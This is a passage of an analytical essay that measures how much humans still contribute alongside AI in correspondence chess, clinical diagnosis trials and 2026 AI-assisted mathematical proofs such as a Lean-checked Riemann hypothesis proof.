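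The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because ICCF could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. Tani (2026) reports in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the players had finished 54% of the games by August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws!" Games with quiet positions tend to finish early, so some of the remaining ones may be livelier. If the remaining games are also all drawn, there will apparently be no champion, because ICCF's rules award first place only to a player with more wins than losses.

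Entries for the championship's preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, but interest has weakened at the top level. Tani has postponed the next final to 2027 and still only hopes to find 17 players for it.

### Rules meant to produce a winner

ICCF's ordinary tie-breaks can't separate players who draw all their games with one another. The first counts wins. The second, called Sonneborn-Berger, adds up the scores of the opponents a player beat, plus half the scores of those the player drew with. The third uses the results of the tied players' games against each other.

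In one seven-player group that finished in 2025, all three failed. According to an ICCF results table, six players drew every game among themselves and beat the seventh. The event's last resort was to favour the player with the lowest rating. The six players' ratings ranged from 1938 to 2410, and a player rated that far above an opponent should normally score about 94%. The ratings may overstate the difference in strength, because ICCF starts most new players at 1800 and the 1938 rating was still uncertain. Even so, a good engine seems to have made a wide range of players equal in this group.

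Organizers can now choose a different first tie-break, the "prediction criterion". Between two fixed points in the game, each player submits a guess at the opponent's reply along with every move, and gets a point for each correct guess. If the game is a draw, the player with more correct guesses gets the tie-break point, and Black gets it if they are level. The news page of the German federation BdF, *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025), lists a memorial tournament that uses this criterion. It will certainly produce a ranking, but the easiest opponent to predict is one who always plays the engine's first choice, so a player might score well just by running the same engine as the opponent.

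Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, has proposed scoring draws more finely. A win counts 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material left counts 3–1, and a draw with equal material counts 2–2. A test tournament of 13 strong players began in November 2025 with this system as the tie-break. Nickel (2025), describing the system in *Not all draws are the same*, noted that about 98% of games in many tournaments are draws. One reader objected that the side with less material sometimes has the better chances, and that players would stop making sacrifices. Rutar, by contrast, expects the system to give White a reason to avoid lifeless openings. Of all the changes, his is the most promising as a measurement, because it records small advantages that the usual scoring of draws misses.

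Another experiment starts games from deliberately unbalanced openings. A participant in the forum thread Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, was pleased to be in an event where he expected 99% of games to be decisive. Such openings will produce wins, but many may go to whoever has the better side.

Chess960 instead reduces the value of preparation by starting the back-row pieces in one of 960 arrangements, so players can't rely on years of research into a single starting position. The seven-player final of ICCF's jubilee Chess960 World Cup ran from August 2022 to June 2026, and everyone played everyone else twice. Iurii Koshmak won with 7½ points out of 12, ahead of Paul Muljadi with 7, and Tibor Csiba and Benjamin Block with 6½ each.

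First place was clear, but the organizers needed an extra tie-break for the lower places. This tie-break favoured the player with the lower Chess960 rating. In the tournament's final report, ICCF (2026) acknowledged that several players had let their time run out and that this had "significantly disturbed the final results". Half a point separated first and second, so those forfeits may have affected the order at the top.

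ICCF has also changed what happens when a player dies. If the player has made at least one move and has no losses on time, adjudicators now decide the unfinished games unless a substitute takes over. If adjudicators had done this in the 33rd final and ruled Dronov's ten games draws, all 17 players would have tied.

### How many games it takes to find the better player

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player is rated D points above the other, the expected score per game is

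E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 100 points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64. After each game, a player gains rating points for scoring more than expected and loses them for scoring less.

Over a few games a player can score 64% by luck, so the question is how many games it takes to rule luck out. Suppose w is the share of games the stronger player wins and l the share the player loses. The edge is e = E − 0.5. A win or a loss lies half a point away from 0.5, and a draw lies exactly on it, so the variance of the score in one game is

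s² = (w + l)/4 − e²

The standard error of an average over n games is s/√n. A common test asks for an edge of at least two standard errors, which means

n = 4s²/e²

If half the games are draws, a 64% score means winning 39% of games and losing 11%. The edge is 0.14 and the variance is 0.125 − 0.0196, or 0.1054. That gives n = 4 × 0.1054/0.0196, about 22 games.

Now suppose 98% of games are draws, and the stronger player wins 1.5% and loses 0.5%. The average score is 0.505, so the edge is only 0.005. The variance is 0.005 − 0.000025, or 0.004975, and n is 4 × 0.004975/0.000025, about 800 games. A finalist in a field of 17 plays 16 games, so reaching 800 would take 50 finals. Played one after another at the pace of the 33rd final, they would last more than 130 years. Even then, the stronger player would have only about an even chance of passing the test, because luck is as likely to lower the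 score as to raise it.

In decisive games, this player is almost as dominant as the first, with three wins for every loss compared with about three and a half. But so many more games are drawn that this player scores only 0.505 overall, which corresponds to an Elo lead of between three and four points, compared with 100 for the first player.

The assumption of 98% is not extreme. The 33rd final had 120 draws in a row, which by the usual statistical rule of thumb means that the true share of decisive games is probably below 2.5%. A run of draws this long could mean that no player adds anything to the engine, or that some players do find better moves but their opponents' engines defend well enough to draw anyway. Either way, the human contribution in points is close to zero. A direct test would enter an engine running on the same hardware with nobody choosing its moves, but it would also need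 hundreds of games to detect a small difference.

### What can still separate the players

Hardware can still decide correspondence games, since players supply their own computers. Edwards considers powerful desktop machines affordable for most players, so this advantage is probably smaller than it was. Opening research can also decide games, but players can now consult a Chinese database that evaluates every opening move, and a shared record of analysis that other people's computers have already done. For the endgame, they have tablebases, which contain the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces, and ICCF lets players claim a win or a draw based on them.

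That leaves patience and reliability. A finalist has to manage 16 games for two or three years, keep within the time limits and enter every move correctly. Half of Edwards's wins came from a clerical error, and forfeits on time upset the jubilee final. These skills could decide a contest between two people with equally good AI. But as in freestyle chess, an engine playing alone would avoid such mistakes, so when they decide the games, the winner is the person who weakened the engine's play least.

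### Why people still watch people play

Over-the-board chess, in which the players sit face to face, bans engines during games. The 2026 world championship match between Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov, which has at most 14 games before tie-breaks, began with four draws. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) reported at the halfway point that Sindarov had won two of the next three games, the first after Gukesh miscalculated in the endgame. The regulations of the governing body, FIDE (2026), forbid the players to agree a draw before Black's 40th move, but such a short match can separate two people mainly because they make mistakes.

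Chess has thrived under the ban. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the psychologist Tom Stafford notes that more people play than ever and that the world championship draws larger audiences in the hall and online. He gives this as a reason not to panic about AI. A team event in London in June 2025 offered a record €500,000 in prizes and attracted 104 grandmasters, according to Chessdom's *FIDE World Rapid and Blitz Team 2025 round 11 results* (2025). Koshmak's prize for winning the jubilee final was €400. The comparison is a little unfair, because a game that takes years would not fill a hall even without engines.

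Stafford's explanation is that people care about the effort behind a champion's skill and want to see the best human win. Sam Kahn is less positive about how chess has fared. In Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, he complains that players used to argue over a finished game with anyone who wandered by, and now feed it into a program that lists their blunders. He also points out that the ban needs policing and has brought a stream of cheating accusations. This is a real problem, and it may be too hard to solve in correspondence chess, because nobody can watch a player at home for two years. CCLA offers "Traditional" games without engines alongside "Advanced" games with them, but the Traditional games depend heavily on players' honesty.

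People have also learned from engines between games. Stafford cites research by Strittmatter and colleagues (2020) on 125 years of professional tournaments, in which the share of moves matching Stockfish's choice rises faster among players born after about 1980, who grew up with strong programs at home. So engines can raise human skill without any kind of merge, though not nearly to the engines' own level. Stafford puts the best engines' ratings above 3600, compared with Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882. If both ratings were on the same scale, the Elo formula would predict fewer than two points for Carlsen in 100 games against such an engine.

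People can therefore still value human skill long after machines have surpassed it, at least where they enjoy the contest for its own sake. The popularity of human chess is not evidence that the best play needs a person. Nor does it support merging, since FIDE preserved the human contest by banning engines from it. It can ban them because a worse move harms only the player who makes it.

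## Medicine: trials of doctors with AI, and of AI alone

A hospital can't ban AI to preserve a human contest, because any worse diagnoses would harm patients. Doctors may also have more to contribute than chess players did, because they can examine the patient. All the studies below concern human-AI teams, not closer kinds of merging.

### Why a trial needs three arms

To measure the human contribution (the team's result minus the AI's own), medical researchers need one group, or arm, of doctors using the AI and another arm in which the AI works alone. A third arm, of doctors without AI, shows how much the AI helps the doctors. Most trials have only the two arms with doctors. Suppose doctors score 75% alone and 82% with AI, an improvement of 7 points. If the AI would have scored 70% alone, the doctors added 12 points, but if it would have scored 90%, they lowered its score by 8.

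A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening left this question open. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported results for about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. For the other half, an AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and helped them look for cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

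This is good evidence for using AI in screening. But the AI never read scans alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the radiologists made its readings better or worse. It does suggest that AI could replace the second radiologist on most scans. Detection rose even though the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, or about 1.1 radiologists per scan instead of two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

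Researchers have reasons for leaving out an AI-only arm. In this trial, it would have meant sending women home based only on a program's output. Regulation and liability rules assume that a human supervises, and insurers have no category for care without a clinician, as epocrates notes. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends two-arm trials by arguing that the relevant question is whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it. That comparison is reasonable if a doctor will be involved whatever the results show, but it can't help anyone decide whether a doctor should be involved.

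### The evidence up to 2024

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people, AI and teams of both on the same task. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023 and covered medicine and many other fields. The meta-analysis used Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

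Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). Compared with the better partner, teams did better when that partner was the human (g = 0.46) and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54).

Two tasks show the split clearly, because the same researchers used the same set-up for both, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Adding people to the AI therefore raised its accuracy by 17 points for birds and lowered it by 4 for reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A better AI also leaves people fewer mistakes to catch, as in chess.

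People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. Showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, so a better display may not fix the problem.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, one of the large language models behind ChatGPT, as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

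The comparison with GPT-4 alone was a secondary analysis, and its design somewhat favoured the model. The researchers had refined the model's instructions beforehand, while the doctors had to write their own. The score also gave credit for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do exhaustively in seconds. But these advantages would not explain why doctors who could use GPT-4 benefited so little from it.

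### Three-arm studies since then

Some of the same researchers tried to fix this by changing how the doctor and the AI worked together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a 2026 trial in which 70 doctors received the same cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed a case, then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. In one arm the AI gave its opinion first, and in the other the doctor did.

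*RareLens* (2026) describes a similar comparison using an AI built for rare diseases, and counts only success from start to finish. In the fourth study in the table, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated written explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, without knowing the outcome of any real case. The table's figures for this study are the estimated shares of explanations that scored at least 4.

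| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | −16 points |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | −5 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | −2 |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | −11.3 |
| *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts* | 64.6% | 85.4% | 53.3% | +32.1 |

Everett and colleagues' new procedure removed most of the loss, and the remaining gap between the teams and the AI was not statistically significant. The doctors' contribution improved, but only to about zero. The AI's diagnoses also seemed less independent when the doctor went first. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

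*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, later updated with tests from 2026) was a larger study with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. In it, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but doctors using it still scored below leading models working alone. The doctors exchanged an average of fewer than two messages with GPT-5.4 per case and left out many of its good recommendations.

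If those doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' and the model's. So the doctors knew useful things that the AI had missed, but they lost more by leaving out its advice than they gained by adding their own. Other AI models can also supply different ideas. Wu and colleagues had models check one another's plans, and teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work, as long as a strong model did the final step.

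Reviews of the wider literature mostly agree. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered 52 clinical studies and concluded that AI helps clinicians, but that teams rarely get the full benefit of combining their strengths. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that teams do not always outperform AI alone, and called the evidence preliminary.

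There are exceptions besides the end-of-life study. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases and found that mixed groups of people and AIs beat groups of only people or only AIs. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) describes work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients in which an algorithm that used experts' intuition beat both the same kind of algorithm without it and the experts alone, who came last.

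In both cases, a procedure combined the doctors' opinions with the AI's, so no doctor could overrule a better answer. Doctors may therefore contribute most to accuracy when they don't have the final say. This would make it harder for a merge to preserve both human usefulness and human control.

Emanuel and three co-authors go much further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), arguing that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors or doctor-AI teams in tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests, and that a doctor checking its work is likely to make it worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the four acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that two of them have financial interests in medical AI. The trials support them on a narrower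 point, that where AI is already clearly better on a written case, doctors who could overrule it have at best matched it.

### When a doctor and an AI disagree

A simple calculation shows why a doctor who knows useful things can still make the result worse. Suppose a patient has one of two possible diseases. The doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the doctor is. Multiplying the probabilities gives four outcomes:

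| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72% | 8% |
| Doctor wrong | 18% | 2% |

The doctor and the AI disagree in 18% + 8% = 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 18/26 of those, or 69%. Always following the AI gives 90% accuracy. Settling each disagreement by tossing a coin gives 72% + 13% = 85%, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI. Somebody who could always tell which was right would reach 98%, so the doctor can add at most 8 points to the AI's accuracy.

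If the team settles a share r of its disagreements correctly, its accuracy is 72% + 26% × r, which is higher than the AI's only if r is above 69%. A doctor who settled two out of three disagreements correctly would make the team slightly less accurate than the AI alone, even though the doctor would feel like a useful check on the AI.

If the AI is right 99% of the time and the doctor is still right 80% of the time, the doctor is right and the AI wrong in only 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8% of cases. The most the doctor can add to the AI's accuracy therefore falls from 8 percentage points to 0.8. They still disagree in nearly 21% of cases, and the AI is right in 96% of those. To improve on the AI alone, the doctor would have to settle more than 96% of the disagreements correctly, including the many in which the doctor's first answer was wrong.

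Real errors may not be independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that whether a second reader helps depends on whether the clinician and the model fail on the same cases. The doctor could raise the 90% AI's accuracy by the full 10 points if the two never failed on the same case, but could add nothing if the doctor also got every one of the AI's failures wrong. Most patients also have more than two possible diagnoses, so a doctor and an AI can disagree when both are wrong. A disagreement is then a reason to order another test, which may help more than choosing between the two answers.

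Real disagreements between physicians and AI can be lopsided. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, a study using a picture-based diagnosis quiz, reports 15.4 cases in which Claude 3.7, an older model from Anthropic, had the advantage for every one in which physicians did. If those are the cases in which only one side was right, someone choosing between the two would have to choose correctly in about 94% of them to match the model's accuracy.

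*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports how clinicians in Kenya handled such disagreements when treating real patients. The 2025 trial included 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Half of the 103 clinicians had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked their notes and raised a red alert for anything it classed as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28% of the time.

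The experts judged the cases afterwards, and a clinician may have noticed something in the room that wasn't in the notes. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the 72% they faulted. The trial had no arm in which the AI treated patients alone, so it can't show how much harm the overrides did.

### What accuracy scores leave out

The Kenyan clinicians with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed for 2.2% of them, compared with 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result slightly favoured the AI group but was not statistically significant. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies to Emanuel's essay and uses this trial to argue that doing better on measurable tasks doesn't necessarily mean providing better care. He wants trials that compare patient outcomes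 under AI alone, doctors alone, and doctors working with AI. Until someone runs them, the argument for leaving the doctor out rests mostly on studies of written cases.

Written cases also leave out the work of gathering information about the patient. Goh and colleagues' cases included the patient's history, physical examination findings and laboratory results. Somebody had collected all of that before GPT-4 scored 92%, so the model did only the reasoning alone. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a Kenyan clinician, Njeri, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the AI that checks her work, which could prompt her but could not hear the heart.

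An examination like that depends on having trained hands and ears in the room, not on outthinking the AI. It would still be of some use to a superintelligence that had no instruments of its own, but a nurse following the AI's directions could do much of it, and better sensors could do more. Doctors also remain necessary for surgery and childbirth because robots can't yet do the work. Their role in asking patients about symptoms is less secure. Medical Economics describes a test with simulated patients in which physicians approved of how Google's AMIE system drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors.

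Consent doesn't require a cleverer doctor either. Whether a patient should accept a risky operation depends partly on how much they fear it and what they want from the years they might gain, which no diagnosis includes. An AI can ask about this, but only the patient can answer, and they don't need any medical knowledge to do so. The doctor's job is to explain the choice honestly and make sure the patient is free to refuse. The end-of-life study suggests that doctors can still improve on an AI's explanations, at least at the one hospital it covered.

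The American Medical Association's 2026 framework, described in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), lists human connection, clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology as lasting duties of physicians. Clinical judgement is the duty a better AI is most likely to take over. Patients may want a person beside them however good the AI is, but that person doesn't need the power to override its diagnosis.

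The law can hold a doctor responsible for a mistake whether or not the doctor reasons better than the AI, though Axios reports that liability for AI errors remains largely unsettled. But if a doctor can't tell the AI's rare mistakes from its many correct answers, making the doctor liable gives patients somebody to blame without doing much to prevent the mistakes. The problem may also get worse with time, because doctors who rely on AI get less practice. Medical Economics cites evidence that this has already happened to specialists who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

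## Mathematics in 2026: what people add to AI proofs

When a doctor and an AI disagree about a patient, no one may ever learn which was right. Mathematicians can settle disagreements more firmly because a computer can check a complete proof step by step, but this check doesn't show how much of the proof came from a person.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. AI did more than find counterexamples, which a lucky search can turn up. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. But the count doesn't distinguish problems that AI solved alone from those it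 solved with a mathematician, so it doesn't measure how much people contributed.

Individual proofs are more informative. The partnerships behind them were all human-AI teams, not closer kinds of merging.

### What Alpöge and Claude proved

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which are scattered irregularly but become rarer at a predictable rate, so a formula can estimate how many lie below any number x. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line. If they do, the estimate is about as reliable as it could be, with an error of at most √x times a factor that grows very slowly. For example,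 there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

Maier notes that every year people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that almost all of them are wrong. Alpöge posted a four-page note rather than a paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that makes every step of a proof explicit enough for a small program, called a kernel, to check.

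Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had finished checking the code by the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel and an independently written one both accepted the proof. Rubinstein also explained why the five theorems, as written in Lean, match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. A kernel can't check this, because it would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

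### Who did what

Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes the strategy. He had Claude work with him to combine two different ideas that worked in a simplified setting. He then "guided us to the right situation" for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

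OpenAI, a competitor, supplied part of the starting point. On 6 October it released 722 papers, each solving a well-known open problem, according to Häggström (2026) in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*. One of them proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that limits the error in the prime estimate less tightly than √x. Alpöge recognized that one of OpenAI's arguments was related to a method the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier version of the Riemann problem. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline begins there and ends with the full proof on 16 November.

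Stepanov's method limits how many points a curve can have. The idea is to build a function of degree d that equals zero at every one of the N points, and does so m times over at each. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

N × m ≤ d

and a larger m gives a tighter limit on N. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge and Claude replaced them with a chain of theta lifts, which are constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain does the work of one more repeat.

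For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X links. The benefit of a chain grows in proportion to its length, but one of its drawbacks grows with the square of the length, and the two balance at about √X. Alpöge chose this as the one detail that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". So Claude contributed at least one major idea as well as technical work.

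Alpöge said he was out of his depth towards the end, when the argument had moved into an area where he had little training. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a summary that he admitted might make no sense. He was still in charge of the project and could have stopped it, but he didn't know enough to overrule Claude on the mathematics. He could trust the result because Lean had checked it.

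The two left most of the explaining undone. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Claude's written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge thought it would be wrong to publish something so unreadable. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of AIs from three companies. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove.

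Most of this history comes from one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude. The Lean files don't record who thought of what, so they can't confirm his part in it. But he had little reason to exaggerate how far Claude surpassed him in his own field. If his account is right, his contribution was large at the beginning and small by the end.

Nobody ran the same model on the problem without Alpöge, so his contribution can't be measured exactly. The closest comparison is from August 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found something new in the attempt. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, examined that work afterwards to understand it. Three months later, Claude succeeded with Alpöge guiding it. This suggests his guidance mattered, but Anthropic may have improved the model in the meantime, and OpenAI's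 papers had also come out by then.

His decision to try may also have been valuable. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035 just before the announcement, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. When somebody asked Claude how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05%. An AI that chose its projects by that forecast would not have started this one. But a company can avoid relying on such forecasts by trying many famous problems at once, and OpenAI's 722 papers suggest that it did something similar.

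### Did a pair beat a laboratory?

In *Cyborg Takeover*, Soundar and alkjash (2026) were surprised that Alpöge and Claude reached the result before OpenAI. They note that mathematicians generally consider ChatGPT better than Claude at research, and that one website credits it with about four times as many proofs. OpenAI has a professional mathematics team, while Anthropic's effort seemed to consist of Alpöge working in his spare time. OpenAI had also produced the best earlier result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Soundar and alkjash use the case to introduce a warning about closely integrated human-AI teams, which they expect to outpace AI working alone. They label the essay "paranoid speculation".

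If a well-matched pair really did beat a better-equipped laboratory, that would be the best evidence so far for a large human contribution, but there are other explanations, most obviously a stronger model. Häggström describes the Claude that Alpöge used as unreleased, so mathematicians who compared the public versions of Claude and ChatGPT were judging different systems. Anthropic's internal models were clearly capable of important research, since one had refuted two central assumptions of computer science in early October. A count of proofs also depends on how many problems a company attempts.

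Computing power could also explain some of it. The work took 41 days, so the Lean proof grew by more than 400,000 lines a day on average. Alpöge may have worked in his spare time, but Claude's work clearly wasn't limited to those hours. OpenAI had also published its clues, so Alpöge could build on OpenAI's work while OpenAI knew nothing about his.

A single win could also be luck. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a good pair is twice as likely as a laboratory to win any given race, and a 50% chance that it has no advantage. The pair would win two-thirds of its races in the first case and half in the second. Seeing it win once should raise that person's estimate of the probability of an advantage from 50% to only 57%.

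In another race, Alpöge's human-AI team seems to have lost. A 2026 entry in *anaguma's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts begun in 2024, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent a year on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they tried to prove that the speed of a smooth flow under a smooth external force can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI researchers then told Buckmaster that an internal model had produced a proof. Counting that as a defeat for the human-AI team would lower the probability in the example from 57% to 47%, slightly below its starting value.

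OpenAI may not have beaten the team fairly. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. If it had, OpenAI's result would be partly based on the team's work.

Their progress was slow until mid-August, when they solved versions of the problem for two related sets of equations. The same two people had been working on it throughout, while the models kept improving. This timing fits the view that the strength of the model matters most, though their months of groundwork probably helped.

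Alpöge's record makes pure luck less likely. In July 2026 he posted a few lines of algebra that settled the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem. *The tool is not the author*, a blog essay about that result, criticizes press coverage for crediting a language model and points to Alpöge's training under the number theorist Manjul Bhargava at Princeton. That training would help him see which problems were ready to be solved. But he also worked at Anthropic, so we can't tell from his successes how much was due to his skill and how much to the quality of the models he could use.

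The Riemann case shows that an expert with an unreleased model and some published clues finished ahead of OpenAI, but not that the expert was the reason. To test that, somebody would have to assign open problems at random to the same model with and without a mathematician, and give both setups the same computing power.

### Proofs that people improved afterwards

The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is a clearer case. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They assumed the same about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, for which a simple method takes about n³ steps for n points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted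 both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent would save about 1% of the steps, even ignoring the method's overheads. The result matters because researchers had relied on the two assumptions to argue that many other problems cannot be solved faster.

In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it. The model had refuted the assumptions before they began. They added a stronger result and a proof that is easier for other people to follow.

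OpenAI's AI-generated proofs of 24 November left people even less to do in finding the results. Maier describes one of them in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). It concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers, which grows as a power of n. Over several decades researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, which outside researchers have since re-proved. OpenAI's November paper proves that no method has a lower exponent.

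Many mathematicians expected an exponent of 2. If one of them had steered the AI by that expectation, it would have searched for something that doesn't exist. So experienced judgement can be a handicap in mathematics too, at least when the experts have guessed wrong. On the same day, OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization.

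People may still have influenced which problems OpenAI's models worked on. In his announcement, Alpöge praised the good taste of the people at OpenAI involved in its mathematical results and said he had benefited from it.

### Why a bad idea does less harm than in chess

A mathematician's bad idea usually just fails to produce a proof, whereas a person who wrongly overrides an AI in chess or medicine can lose the game or harm a patient. A team can therefore try the person's idea alongside the AI's and keep whichever leads to a proof that passes the checker.

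Suppose a team has enough computing power for ten separate attempts at a problem, and each approach that the AI picks has a 3.5% chance of working. The AI alone would then solve the problem with probability

1 − (1 − 0.035)¹⁰ = 30.0%

If the team uses one of the ten attempts on a mathematician's idea that has a 5% chance of working, the probability becomes

1 − (1 − 0.035)⁹ × (1 − 0.05) = 31.1%

The mathematician adds 1.1 percentage points even though 19 out of 20 of their ideas fail, because the ideas only have to do better than whatever the AI would have tried next. The chess player and the doctor in the earlier examples had to be right most of the time to break even.

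This bar also rises as the AI improves. If each of the AI's approaches had a 20% chance of working, it would solve the problem alone 89.3% of the time. Giving one of its attempts to the same mathematician would lower that to 87.2%. Chess followed the same pattern, with a player of constant skill helping a weak engine and holding back a strong one. Proof-checking makes it easier for people to contribute for a while, but it doesn't guarantee that they always will.

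AI also seems to have taken over the work in a similar order to chess. Alpöge set the direction while Claude handled the technical argument, much as chess players once chose which lines their engines examined. *Cyborg periods* allows for fields where people are useful to AI only very briefly, or where AI skips that stage.

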